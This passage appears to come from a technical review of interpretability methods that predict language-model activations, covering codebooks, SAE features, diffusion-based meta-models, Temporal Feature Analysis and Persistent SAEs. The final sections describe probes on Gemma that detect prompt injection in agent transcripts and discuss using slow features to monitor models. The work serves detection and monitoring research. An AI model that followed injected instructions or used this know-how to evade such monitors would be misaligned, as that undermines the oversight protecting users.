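Uneven use is a bigger problem for masked prediction. Suppose one entry in a codebook of 8,192 accounts for 90% of activations and the rest are equally common. The average information per symbol is then

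0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(8,191/0.1) ≈ 1.8 bits,

far less than 13. A meta-model could be right 90% of the time by always predicting the common entry. If every activation had the same code, it could reach zero loss without learning anything, as in the collapse of a JEPA. Researchers should therefore report how often each code occurs and compare the meta-model's loss with that of a model that knows only these frequencies.

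Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by starting with codebook entries that are far apart and by moving any entry that goes unused for 100 training steps to a vector that the codebook represents badly. Moving unused entries increased the change in confidence only slightly, from 0.714 to 0.729, in the one setting where they tested it.

### SAE features as symbols

An SAE describes an activation with several symbols at once, each with its own strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses SAEs of a typical size, with 131,072 features for activations of 2,048 numbers and exactly 32 features active at a time. The table shows the maximum information each kind of target could contain for an activation of that size.

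| Target | Maximum information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Original numbers, 16 bits each | 32,768 |
| One of five letters for each number | 4,755 |
| One entry from a codebook of 8,192 | 13 |
| Strongest SAE feature only | 17 |
| Set of 32 active SAE features | 426 |
| Set of 32 active SAE features, with 16-bit strengths | 938 |

The simplest option is to keep only the strongest feature and predict it with a softmax, but this discards the other 31. Treating each set of features as one symbol keeps them all but creates far too many symbols. When Yu and colleagues did this with the five strongest features of each token in a collection of news articles, they got 176,251 symbols, compared with 1,834 when they used only the strongest feature. Most of the 176,251 are probably too rare for a meta-model to learn much about.

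A more practical target is a separate yes-or-no answer for each feature. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that feature i is active, the loss is

−Σ log pᵢ over active features − Σ log(1 − pᵢ) over inactive features.

With 32 of 131,072 features active, a meta-model that always predicted "inactive" would be right 99.98% of the time, so accuracy is almost uninformative. A useful baseline would predict each feature's overall frequency. Predicting each feature separately has the same weakness as predicting letters separately, because the predictions don't show which features occur together. The meta-model would also have to predict the features' strengths, either with squared error, which again leads it to predict averages, or by putting them into bins.

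SAE features have one clear advantage over codes because researchers have already worked out what some of the features respond to. If a meta-model gives a high probability to a feature for academic citations at a hidden position, a person can understand the prediction without further analysis. A brief search found no published model that predicts SAE features across a sequence, although one may exist.

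The disadvantage is that the targets depend on the SAE's assumptions, which masked prediction would otherwise avoid. Training a meta-model to predict SAE features doesn't encourage it to learn about anything the SAE failed to represent, unless that helps predict the features.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

Any vocabulary limits in advance what a meta-model can learn to predict. A codebook mostly preserves the largest differences between activations. Suppose a network represents the topic of a text as +10 or −10 on one coordinate and whether a claim is false as +0.5 or −0.5 on another. A codebook with two entries has a squared error of 0.25 if it separates the topics and 100 if it separates true claims from false ones. It will therefore separate the topics, and the meta-model will never have to predict whether a claim is false, even if the network's answer depends on it.

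A codebook with four entries would be enough for this example, but n independent yes-or-no properties have 2ⁿ combinations, so 8,192 entries can separate all the combinations of only 13 properties. If activations contain thousands of concepts in superposition, a single codebook can't represent them all.

Splitting each vector into parts with separate codebooks makes much better use of the entries. Sixteen codebooks of 8,192 entries each would carry up to 208 bits, and the meta-model would need only 16 softmaxes. Tamkin and colleagues split their MLP outputs into 16 parts in this way, and the language model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 48.5%, although they also used a higher learning rate for the codebooks. Hsu and colleagues suggest combining codebooks of different sizes, so that some targets are broad and others detailed.

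A researcher could also improve the vocabulary as HuBERT does in its second round, by training a meta-model on a first set of codes, clustering its internal representations, and using those clusters as the next targets. The new clusters might capture distinctions that were too small to affect the original ones but help predict other activations. But the new codes would describe the meta-model's representations, so each round could move them further from what the target network computes. One check would be to train meta-models with several different vocabularies and look for concepts that appear in all of them.

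## Can removing noise take the place of filling in blanks?

BERT already removes noise to a small extent, because some of the positions it has to predict contain a random word instead of a blank. Activations are continuous, so a researcher can corrupt them by any amount, from slightly to completely. Denoising means training a network to recover the clean vector from the corrupted one. It lets a meta-model represent several possible answers without a codebook, although it still uses squared error.

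### Noise as a partial mask

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn by denoising. Luo and colleagues used a version called flow matching. Take a clean, standardized activation z₀ and a vector ε of random numbers from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then draw a noise level t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε.

The vector is clean at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1, when it gives as little information about the activation as a blank gives about the missing word. In between, every coordinate is partly visible. Masking coordinates is the special case in which some have a noise level of 0 and the rest have a level of 1.

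The network receives z_t and t, and predicts the difference between the noise and the clean vector. The loss is

‖u(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²,

where u is the network's prediction. Predicting this difference amounts to predicting the clean vector, because z₀ = z_t − t(ε − z₀).

A linear denoiser that treated coordinates separately could explain (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²) of each coordinate's variance, which is 99% at t = 0.1, 50% at t = 0.5 and 1% at t = 0.9. To do much better, the network has to use the relations between coordinates. For example, if it can infer from many noisy coordinates that the text is probably in French, it can adjust its guess for every coordinate that French affects.

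### How small steps avoid the average

Under squared error, the best guess for the clean vector is still an average, taken over all the clean vectors that could have produced the mixture. But the network doesn't have to jump to this average. To generate an activation, a researcher starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a short way in the predicted direction, from noise level t to a lower level t′:

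z_t′ = z_t + (t′ − t) u(z_t, t).

Suppose each data point is a single number, equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best guess for the clean number is then tanh((1 − t) z_t / t²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Starting from a noise value of 0.5 and taking four equal steps gives the following values.

| Noise level t | Current value | Best guess for the clean number |
|---|---|---|
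| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

The first guess is 0, the useless average, and a single step from t = 1 to t = 0 would have ended there. As the noise level falls, a value slightly above zero becomes stronger evidence for 1, so the guess moves towards 1. A starting value of −0.5 would have led to −1. With a perfect denoiser and enough small steps, the samples follow the distribution of the data, however many peaks it has.

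The same thing happens with real activations. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, applied Luo and colleagues' method to ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. Activations generated in one step bunched together near the centre of the data, while those generated in 1,000 steps covered the same region as real ones. For Llama 8B, Luo and colleagues found that 20 steps were enough to make generated and real activations look alike on a plot of the first two principal components.

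A sample is a realistic activation, but only one of the possibilities. A researcher would have to draw many samples to estimate how likely a hidden word is to be plural, whereas a linear probe on the conditional mean gives the probability directly. But the flow-matching loss can't fall below zero, so it avoids a problem with mixture models, which can keep improving their score by narrowing their peaks.

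### A meta-model of Llama's activations

Luo and colleagues call their meta-model a Generative Latent Prior, or GLP. They trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on activations from the middle layer of Llama 1B, and one with 3.4 billion on activations from the middle layer of Llama 8B. Each was trained on one billion activations, and the longest run took 5.6 days on a single GPU. They left out the special token that begins each document, which often has massive activations. A GLP is a stack of feedforward blocks with no attention, because it processes one activation at a time.

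The loss fell smoothly as they spent more computation, following the formula

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Halving the distance to the estimated floor of 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. The floor is above zero because different combinations of activation and noise can produce the same mixture, so even a perfect denoiser makes errors.

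For the largest Llama 1B model, the formula gives a loss of about 0.76 per coordinate. Always guessing zero would give 2, since the target is the difference between two independent quantities that each have a variance of 1. The linear denoiser that treats each coordinate separately would average π/2, or about 1.57, over all noise levels. So the GLP has learned a good deal about how the coordinates are related. It is less clear how much of what it learned is nonlinear. The natural baseline for testing that would be a linear denoiser that uses the correlations between coordinates, like the regressions in the mouse experiments.

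Luo and colleagues measured the quality of the generated activations with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of vectors. Lower is better, and the best possible score for Llama 1B is about 0.22, the distance between two sets of real activations. The largest GLP for Llama 1B scored 0.53, while an SAE's reconstructions scored 1.99, even though the SAE started from real activations and the GLP started from noise. The GLP's advantage was much smaller for Llama 8B, where it scored 5.93 and the SAE scored 6.91. Two sets of real activations from that model differed by 2.60.

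This measure can't show whether the GLP has learned anything that PCA would miss, because samples from a normal distribution with the right average and covariance would score as well as real activations. The comparison with SAEs is also uneven, because the SAE for Llama 1B had 0.1 billion parameters, a fifth as many as the smallest GLP, and its training sacrifices some accuracy for sparsity, which is supposed to make the SAE readable.

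A better test is to put the reconstructed activations back into the target network, as Dordevic did with predicted weights in her digit classifiers. Luo and colleagues mixed real Llama 8B activations with an equal share of noise, denoised them in 20 steps and ran the remaining layers on the result. Llama's loss on text rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for an SAE's reconstructions, so the denoised activations keep most of the information the later layers use.

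But the noise may remove less information than the SAE. At t = 0.5, the noise and the signal have equal variance, so each coordinate can carry up to half a bit, and a whole Llama 8B activation up to 2,048 bits. With 32 of its 131,072 features active at a time, the SAE would carry at most 938 bits. A fairer comparison would match how much information the two keep, or vary the noise level and the number of active features and compare the curves.

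### Concepts in single units

Luo and colleagues then looked for human concepts inside the GLP. They passed slightly noisy activations through it once and recorded its hidden units, which they call meta-neurons. For each of their 113 yes-or-no tasks, they shortlisted 512 units, chose the best one on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5. They also trained probes on all the units together.

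| Units | Llama 1B, best unit | Llama 1B, all units | Llama 8B, best unit | Llama 8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Coordinates of the activation | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| The target's MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP units | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The GLP has the best single units for both models. But the SAE is the weakest competitor, and the GLP's lead over Llama's own MLP neurons, which need no meta-model, is 0.05. When the probes can use all the units, the GLP has no advantage over its input activation. It has gathered information into single units, but that information was already easy to read from the whole activation. The experiment didn't vary the number of labelled examples, so it doesn't show whether a GLP would reduce the number of labels needed the way BERT did.

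Having more units to choose from doesn't fully explain why the GLP does well. For Llama 1B, it has more units than the SAE has features (196,608 against 16,384), but for Llama 8B it has fewer (98,304 against 131,072) and still does better. Single-unit scores also rose with training, with no sign of levelling off. This link between the loss and usefulness is encouraging, since better predictions often brought no such benefit in the work on mouse brains and on weights. But it holds among GLPs of the same design, and it may not hold between different objectives.

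The architecture may partly explain why individual units can have a meaning here, since each block of a GLP applies a nonlinear function to every unit separately. The denoising loss alone would not single out particular units.

A high score still doesn't show what a unit represents. One unit had an AUC of 0.74 at detecting whether one sentence contradicts another. Luo and colleagues describe the texts that activate it most as expressions of disagreement, but all three of their examples contain "but", so the unit could be responding to contrast in general. They also needed labels to find these units, so their results don't show that someone could discover concepts by examining a GLP's units without labels.

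Hinjos and Urcelay tested more directly whether a GLP finds anything new, using 110 annotations of parts of proteins, such as zinc fingers and sites where a chemical group attaches. In the smaller of two ESM-2 models, the best GLP unit had an average AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.877 for the model's own neurons and 0.845 for SAE features. The ranking was less consistent for ten continuous properties, such as a protein's weight or charge. The GLP led on these in the smaller model, but the SAE had a slight and uncertain lead in the larger one.

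The GLP unit was better than the best SAE feature on 104 of the 110 annotations. For 94 of these 104, a probe that combined up to 20 SAE features did as well as the GLP unit. Linear regression on the SAE features also predicted a median of 76% of the variation in the winning GLP units. Results for the larger model were similar. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that the GLP mostly concentrates information that the SAE spreads over several features. This is useful because one unit is easier to examine than 20, but it gives little reason to think that the SAE missed many concepts by assuming that activations are sparse sums of features.

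### Correcting steered activations

A GLP can also repair activations that steering has pushed too far. Luo and colleagues add noise to the steered activation up to t = 0.5 and then remove it in 20 steps. The noise hides small unnatural details, which the GLP replaces with typical ones, while a large shift, such as a more positive tone, mostly survives. In one example, Llama 8B was continuing a text about a government's building plans. With steering alone, it wrote a 1 followed by a long string of zeros, but with the correction it described a 1,000 km railway line.

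When steering sentiment, 500 SAE features and three personality traits, the correction improved the balance between fluency and the intended effect. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. A GLP trained on the base version of Llama 8B also worked on the version trained to follow instructions, so small changes to the target network may not require a new meta-model.

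Hinjos and Urcelay also found a large benefit, but with side effects. They steered the smaller ESM-2 model towards proteins that repel or attract water while it repeatedly rewrote parts of a sequence. At a moderate strength, steering in the two directions produced proteins that differed by 3.5 standard deviations with the correction and 0.2 without it. But even without steering, the correction made the proteins about 1.8 standard deviations more water-repellent. Moving an activation towards the typical range can add content that typical activations have.

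The correction's benefit to the activations also disappeared once the model turned them into a sequence. Strong steering raised the GLP's loss on the activations from 0.87 to 1.74, and one correction lowered it to 0.94. But when Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished sequences back into ESM-2, the new activations were no more typical with the correction than without it. The predicted quality of the proteins' folding dropped either way, which the researchers attribute to how much of each sequence the model rewrote.

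For interpretability, pulling activations towards typical ones can be a disadvantage. A rare activation may be an artefact of steering or a real state of the network that a researcher would want to know about, and the correction would alter either. Using the GLP's loss to flag such activations, without correcting them, avoids this problem.

### One activation at a time

A GLP predicts each activation only from a noisy version of the same activation, never from other cells of the grid. In this respect it is closer to an autoencoder than to BERT, and Luo and colleagues themselves compare the noise to the bottleneck of an SAE. In the earlier example of French text and private coin tosses, training rewards a GLP as much for representing the coin toss as for representing the language.

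Denoising preserves small distinctions better than a codebook. In the earlier example, a codebook with two entries did not record whether a claim was false, which the network represented as ±0.5. At a noise level of 0.1, that property shrinks to ±0.45, but the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the denoiser can detect the property and use it to reduce its error. Because training covers all noise levels, it rewards the meta-model for learning both broad and fine distinctions.

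Luo and colleagues also trained a GLP on all 16 layers of Llama 1B, with the layer's position as an extra input. This model generated slightly less realistic activations for the middle layer than a GLP specialized for that layer (0.66 against 0.55 in Fréchet distance). It still processed each activation alone, so it could not learn how one layer's activation depends on another's. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together in future work.

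### A masked model with a diffusion output

Research on image generation suggests how to combine denoising with masking. In *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that a model needs a codebook to predict parts of an image one after another. They replaced the softmax with a diffusion model that represents the distribution of each hidden part, and used it with fixed prediction orders and masking. They report strong results without a codebook and hope that others will try the method on other continuous data. *Multimodal Latent Language Modeling with Next-Token Diffusion* describes a related left-to-right method that predicts words and continuous vectors with the same transformer.

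For activations, a transformer would read the visible cells of the grid and produce a vector c at each hidden position. A small denoiser would then receive c along with the noisy version of the hidden activation, and training would adjust both networks to reduce

‖u(z_t, t, c) − (ε − z₀)‖².

A researcher would run the transformer once and the small denoiser many times to generate a hidden activation. They would study what the meta-model had learned by examining c and the transformer's internal vectors, without generating anything.

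This would force the transformer to learn information that an average leaves out. In the earlier example, two contexts have the same conditional mean, but the hidden word is a plural noun or a singular verb in one, and a plural verb or a singular noun in the other. If the noisy activation suggests a plural, the best guess for the noun coordinate goes up in the first context and down in the second. The denoiser can get both right only if c distinguishes the two contexts.

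The noise level determines how much the meta-model depends on the context. When there is little noise, the activation is almost fully visible and c adds hardly anything. With pure noise, the denoiser has only c to go on, but its best guess is just the conditional mean. At intermediate levels, c has to convey which properties go together, so it may be worth sampling these levels more often in training.

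A researcher could also train a second denoiser without c and compare the two losses at each noise level. If both denoisers are perfect, adding up the differences with suitable weights gives the mutual information between the hidden activation and its context. A diffusion output would therefore provide both a representation and the mutual information estimate that the reader in the forum discussion wanted for two sets of neurons.

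The choice of mask would matter as much as before. If the visible cells fully determine the hidden activation, the transformer can calculate it and include it in c, and the denoiser then only has to copy it.

There seems to be no published study of this combination on a language model's activations. But the separate pieces exist, and a first attempt could be run with modest compute, since Luo and colleagues trained each of their models on one GPU.

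### Conditional diffusion inside language models

Some researchers have conditioned diffusion models of activations on something else, usually to control a model or generate text. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) conditions its diffusion model on descriptions such as "Be helpful", and trains it on single activations from about 270,000 labelled examples. To steer the target network, it partly turns an activation back into noise under one description and regenerates it under another.

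They also use the model to classify activations. For each candidate description, they turn an activation partly into noise and back using that description, then choose the description that gives the most accurate reproduction. This would let a person ask about an activation in ordinary language, but the measure is odd because any description would return exactly the original activation if the steps were small enough. The scores therefore reflect the errors from taking large steps. These errors may well be smaller for the right description, but that isn't guaranteed. The method also relies on labelled text, which masked prediction was supposed to make less necessary.

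In *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) used visible context in a way closer to masking. They removed the lower layers of two 8-billion-parameter language models and trained a diffusion model to rebuild the missing activations from the vectors of the input tokens. They chose a layer near the bottom of each model, the third in Llama and the second in Qwen, partly because the activations there vary in fewer directions.

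Kong and colleagues report that diffusion worked better than a network with the same number of parameters that predicted the activations directly. This is surprising because the tokens determine these activations completely, so one would expect squared error to be enough. One possible reason is that denoising runs the same network repeatedly, which gives it more computation. Another is that a network too small to calculate the exact answer is left with several plausible ones. If the second reason is right, a diffusion output could be useful even when the mask leaves no real ambiguity. Kong and colleagues also trained their model to preserve the target's next-token predictions, so the result doesn't depend on denoising alone.

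*ChainFlow* (2026) comes closest to predicting activations from their neighbours. Like EAGLE, it drafts tokens for a larger model to check, but it uses flow matching to do so. It compresses windows of up to 16 of the larger model's activations and predicts upcoming ones in this compressed form. The flow starts from an extrapolation of the preceding activations rather than from pure noise, on the assumption that these roughly indicate the next ones. The flow alone does not make each prediction depend on the tokens already chosen, so *ChainFlow* adds a small correction based on the preceding token. EAGLE dealt with the same problem by giving its draft model the chosen token.

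## How much of an activation can be predicted from earlier ones?

Predicting an activation from earlier ones is masked prediction in which only the positions before the hidden one are visible. In a left-to-right model, the earlier activations and the current token fully determine the current activation, so in principle the predictor is missing only the current token. The practical questions are how much of the activation a predictor far simpler than the target network can recover, and whether the part it recovers has a different meaning from the part it misses.

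### Looking ahead from one vector

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how much a single activation reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New" and then "York", and they tried to recover "York" from the activation at "in".

One of the paper's methods is close to masked prediction of activations. A linear model takes the activation at some layer and predicts the final-layer activation one position later. GPT-J's output layer then converts that prediction into a token. A second linear model, which predicts the token directly, was about equally accurate.

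The best method reused GPT-J as the predictor. Pal and colleagues copied the activation into a second run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, and trained that prompt's ten vectors so that the model continued as it had in the original run. At some layers, this recovered the later token more than 48% of the time, and it did best at layer 14. A baseline that used only how often one token follows another reached 20.1%.

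The 48% is somewhat inflated. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. The second run also received the token in between ("New"), so the prediction didn't rely on the activation alone. The margin over the baseline is therefore more informative than the 48%.

Draft models such as EAGLE have since predicted activations to speed up text generation. In interpretability, researchers have more recently studied how much of a whole activation can be predicted from earlier ones, not just which tokens it leads to.

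### How much activations overlap

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) approximated each activation in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with the closest weighted sum of the preceding activations. With 500 preceding tokens, these sums accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

This method chooses the weights after seeing the activation it is supposed to explain, so it is not a forecast. Suppose the preceding activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Weighted sums of them can reproduce either (0.6, −0.8, 0) or (−0.6, 0.8, 0) perfectly, but nothing in the context indicates which to expect. Having more vectors to combine also improves the fit. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, so 500 vectors in random directions would account for 22% of the variance of unrelated random data. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the figure for unrelated text would probably be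 higher.

Lubana and colleagues also found that activations later in a text vary in more directions, presumably because they reflect more context. This increase disappeared when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

### Do SAEs assume that tokens are unrelated?

According to Lubana and colleagues, these measurements conflict with an assumption built into SAEs. Apart from a constant factor, the SAE loss for a whole text is

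Σ ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ Σ R(z_t),

where x_t is the activation at position t, D is the dictionary, z_t contains the strengths of the features, R is the sparsity penalty and λ sets its weight. Minimizing this loss amounts to finding the most probable features under a prior proportional to

e^(−λR(z₁)) × e^(−λR(z₂)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T)).

The prior is a product of separate factors, so it implies that the quantities are independent. Because the factors all have the same form, it also implies that late tokens need no more features than early ones.

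The limit on active features can also make an SAE's features switch on and off even when the activation changes smoothly. If activations near some point vary in 30 directions and the SAE can use only 20 features at a time, no single set of features can capture all the variation, so the SAE has to use different sets for neighbouring activations.

The independence argument is weaker than it sounds, because a prior favors some solutions without ruling out the others. If every activation in a French text contains the direction for French, an SAE can activate its French feature on every token. The prior just doesn't favor features that were active on recent tokens.

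### Splitting an activation in two

Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, gives such a discount. It approximates each activation as

x_t ≈ D p_t + D n_t,

where p_t is a predictable code and n_t is a new code. To compute p_t, TFA first converts every activation into a code with the dictionary. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the earlier codes, giving more weight to those that are more relevant to the current one. TFA scales this average to fit x_t and passes what is left to an ordinary SAE:

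n_t = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D p_t)),

where σ keeps only the largest values. Training minimizes the average of

‖x_t − D(p_t + n_t)‖² + λR(n_t).

The penalty applies only to the new code, so TFA incurs no penalty for representing information that resembles the past. TFA still assumes that the new parts of different tokens are independent, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong.

A small example without the dictionary shows what "predictable" means here. The past activations are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and the current one is (5, 3, 2), with a squared length of 38. A forecast made in advance could be the average of the past activations, (2, 2, 0). Its squared error is 14, so it accounts for 63% of the squared length. Scaling the forecast to fit the current activation gives a predictable part of (4, 4, 0) and a new part of (1, −1, 2), and raises the share to 84%. The attention layer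 also uses the current activation to choose its weights. With weights of 5/8 and 3/8, the predictable part after scaling is (5, 3, 0), and the share rises to 89%.

TFA's predictable part is therefore the part of an activation that resembles earlier activations, which can be much larger than the part one could predict from them alone. In strict masked prediction, the attention layer would have no access to x_t.

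### How well the split works

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and several SAEs on one billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK, the best of these SAEs, fixes the average number of active features per token but lets individual tokens have more or fewer. The table shows the percentage of variance explained.

| Text | BatchTopK SAE | TFA | TFA's predictable part | TFA's new part | Prediction module trained alone |
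|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 72 | 73 | 11 | 64 | 29 |
| Web text | 79 | 79 | 17 | 66 | 40 |
| Code | 75 | 75 | 14 | 65 | 33 |

TFA reconstructs activations about as well as the SAE. The last column gives the closest estimate of how much of an activation a simple predictor can recover, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The module appears to use the current activation to choose its weights, which helps it, but a predictor with more than one layer might do better.

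The predictable part makes up 74% to 80% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues compare the length figure with the 80% from their earlier measurement. But that measurement was of variance after subtracting the average activation, whereas length includes anything that all activations have in common.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports worse results for TFA. On Gemma 2 2B, TFA explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, it explained 91%, compared with 94% for the SAE. Luo's team was comparing TFA with a method of their own, and they used half as many training activations as Lubana's team. The smaller training set may have hurt TFA most, since its attention layer alone had about 1.07 billion parameters, compared with 76 million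 for the whole Gemma SAE.

The split can also fail during training, because either part can learn to reconstruct what the other should. In Llama, the new part often dominated the reconstruction until Lubana and colleagues changed how that part selects features. They suggest using two losses, one for reconstructing the activation from the predictable part alone and one for reconstructing the remainder. This would bring TFA closer to masked prediction, especially if the attention layer also no longer received the current activation as input.

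### What the two parts contain

The predictable part changes slowly over a text and the new part changes quickly. Lubana and colleagues separated Gemma's activations into slow and fast components and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Like the new code, SAE codes were closer to the fast component (0.54) than to the slow one (about 0.36).

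In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, predictable codes were more alike within an event than between events. SAE codes tended to group tokens by word, such as occurrences of "and". In chat transcripts, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's, even though TFA had trained on a version of Gemma without chat training.

Some of this follows from how TFA works, because averages over overlapping stretches of text change slowly no matter what is being averaged. A running average of ordinary SAE features would therefore be a useful baseline.

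Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The predictable codes related the parts of these sentences in much the same way as in unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues take this as evidence that the codes capture the correct reading. But codes that didn't represent the difference between the two sentences would produce the same result.

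A test that changed Gemma's activations is more convincing. The researchers assigned random words to the squares of a 3-by-3 grid and had Gemma read a 500-token walk between neighbouring squares. The predictable codes reproduced the grid when plotted in two dimensions. The researchers then replaced the predictable code at the end of the walk with the one for a different square. For four of the nine squares, Gemma's predictions changed to fit the new location. Replacing the new code instead worked for two of those four squares, and replacing SAE codes had essentially no such effect.

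The predictable code is harder to read than an SAE's. Haoyan Luo and colleagues found that the codes TFA uses for reconstruction had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token on Gemma, versus about 20 for a standard SAE. The new code is sparse, and many of its features have recognizable meanings, such as slang or optimism. In an automated test where a language model explains a feature and then predicts when it is active, these features scored 0.78, while those of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.87.

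### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

Another way to find slowly changing information is to reward features for staying similar from one token to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for 20% of an SAE's features, which they intended for high-level information such as the topic. Let z be these features at one token and z′ the same features at the token before. In a batch of N such pairs, the extra loss for pair i is

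−log [e^(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / (e^(s(zᵢ, z′₁)) + … + e^(s(zᵢ, z′_N)))],

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles exchanged. Here s is cosine similarity. Like other contrastive losses, this one guards against collapse. With two pairs, constant features give a loss of 0.69, while features that are identical within each pair and at right angles between pairs give 0.31.

This method, called T-SAE, is less closely related to masked prediction because it never predicts an activation. But it has a similar effect, because training doesn't reward the high-level features for encoding information specific to one token.

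Bhalla and colleagues tested T-SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B using exam questions. Probes on T-SAE features were better than probes on other SAEs' features at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from. They were as good or slightly worse at identifying parts of speech. Identifying which question a token came from is close to the T-SAE training task, since neighbouring tokens nearly always belong to the same question. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), other researchers use T-SAEs to study reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reasoning develops over many tokens.

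A drawback is that the researcher has to choose the number of high-level features in advance. When Haoyan Luo and colleagues measured how long features lasted in a T-SAE, they found no clear separation between the high-level group and the rest.

### Do past features help?

Haoyan Luo and colleagues first checked whether the features of ordinary SAEs last. After a feature became active, they measured how strongly later activations pointed in its direction. In normal documents, this signal faded roughly in proportion to τ^(−0.32), where τ is the number of tokens since the feature was active. It faded faster in texts assembled from sentences of different documents, with an exponent of about −0.9. On these curves, the signal after 100 tokens is 23% of its strength after one token in normal documents and 1.6% in the mixed texts.

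They then tested whether past features improve the reconstruction of later activations. They added the features from τ tokens earlier, with one learned weight per feature, to the SAE's reconstruction of the current activation. For a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia 160M, features from the previous token removed 0.89% of the remaining error, and features from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.22%. On Gemma, the reduction was about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Features from the mixed texts gave no improvement.

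These gains are tiny. The SAE leaves about 27% of the variance in Gemma's activations unexplained, so recovering 0.4% of that error explains only about 0.1% more of the total variance. Earlier activations could still predict much of the current one, because the SAE already takes the current activation as input, and that contains most of what the past could contribute. A more flexible correction might recover more, but the result suggests that giving an SAE a memory will not improve its reconstructions much.

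### Learning how long each feature lasts

A Persistent SAE gives each feature a memory anyway. If a_j(t) is the strength of feature j at token t, the SAE reconstructs the activation from a running average,

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

and learns a separate λ_j between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on one token and 0 afterwards. With λ = 0.9, its running average is 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, halving about every 6.6 tokens. With λ = 0.13, it is 0.87, 0.11, 0.015, so the feature behaves almost as if it had no memory.

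Most features ended up with short memories after training. In Pythia 160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95% of features had a λ below about 0.45. Even the features that Haoyan Luo and colleagues call slow, the 1% with the highest λ, often have short memories. Among their published examples, the highest λ is 0.70 for Pythia and 0.92 for Gemma, so the running average halves in about two tokens for Pythia and eight for Gemma. Memory did not improve reconstruction, which is consistent with the small gains in the earlier test. Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK SAEs.

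The learned λ is more useful for sorting features without labels. Slow features respond to subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict, while fast ones respond to specific strings such as "U.S. Pat. No.". In texts that switch between exam subjects, a probe using only the slowest 1% of Gemma's features identified the current subject with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for all features.

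The researchers also tried the baseline missing from the TFA experiments, a running average of ordinary SAE features. With λ fixed at 0.9 and all features available, it reached an AUC of 0.91, better than the Persistent SAE, but with a random 1% of features it reached only 0.64. Reconstructions from these averages explained at most 33% of the variance. Simple averaging is therefore enough to track the subject of a text, but a Persistent SAE concentrates this information in a few features while still reconstructing the activations.

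A final experiment concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The researchers gave Gemma records of an agent's work and trained probes to detect an injection at the end of the suspicious text. They then applied these probes up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at first, but the signal from slow features lasted longer. A feature with λ = 0.92 keeps essentially nothing from 350 tokens earlier, so unless other features retain information for much longer, the late signal must come from slow features becoming active again. In that case, Gemma's own activations preserved the information. Moving Gemma's activation along a direction built from slow features also had the largest effect on its judgement of whether an injection had occurred. The experiment did not test whether such features affect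 the agent that read the injection.

### Is the predictable part more useful than the new part?

For monitoring, the predictable part seems more useful, because what we want to monitor tends to last. For example, if a model is following an injected instruction, we want to detect that for as long as it continues, not just at the word where the instruction ends. The new part mostly reflects the current word, which a person can read directly.

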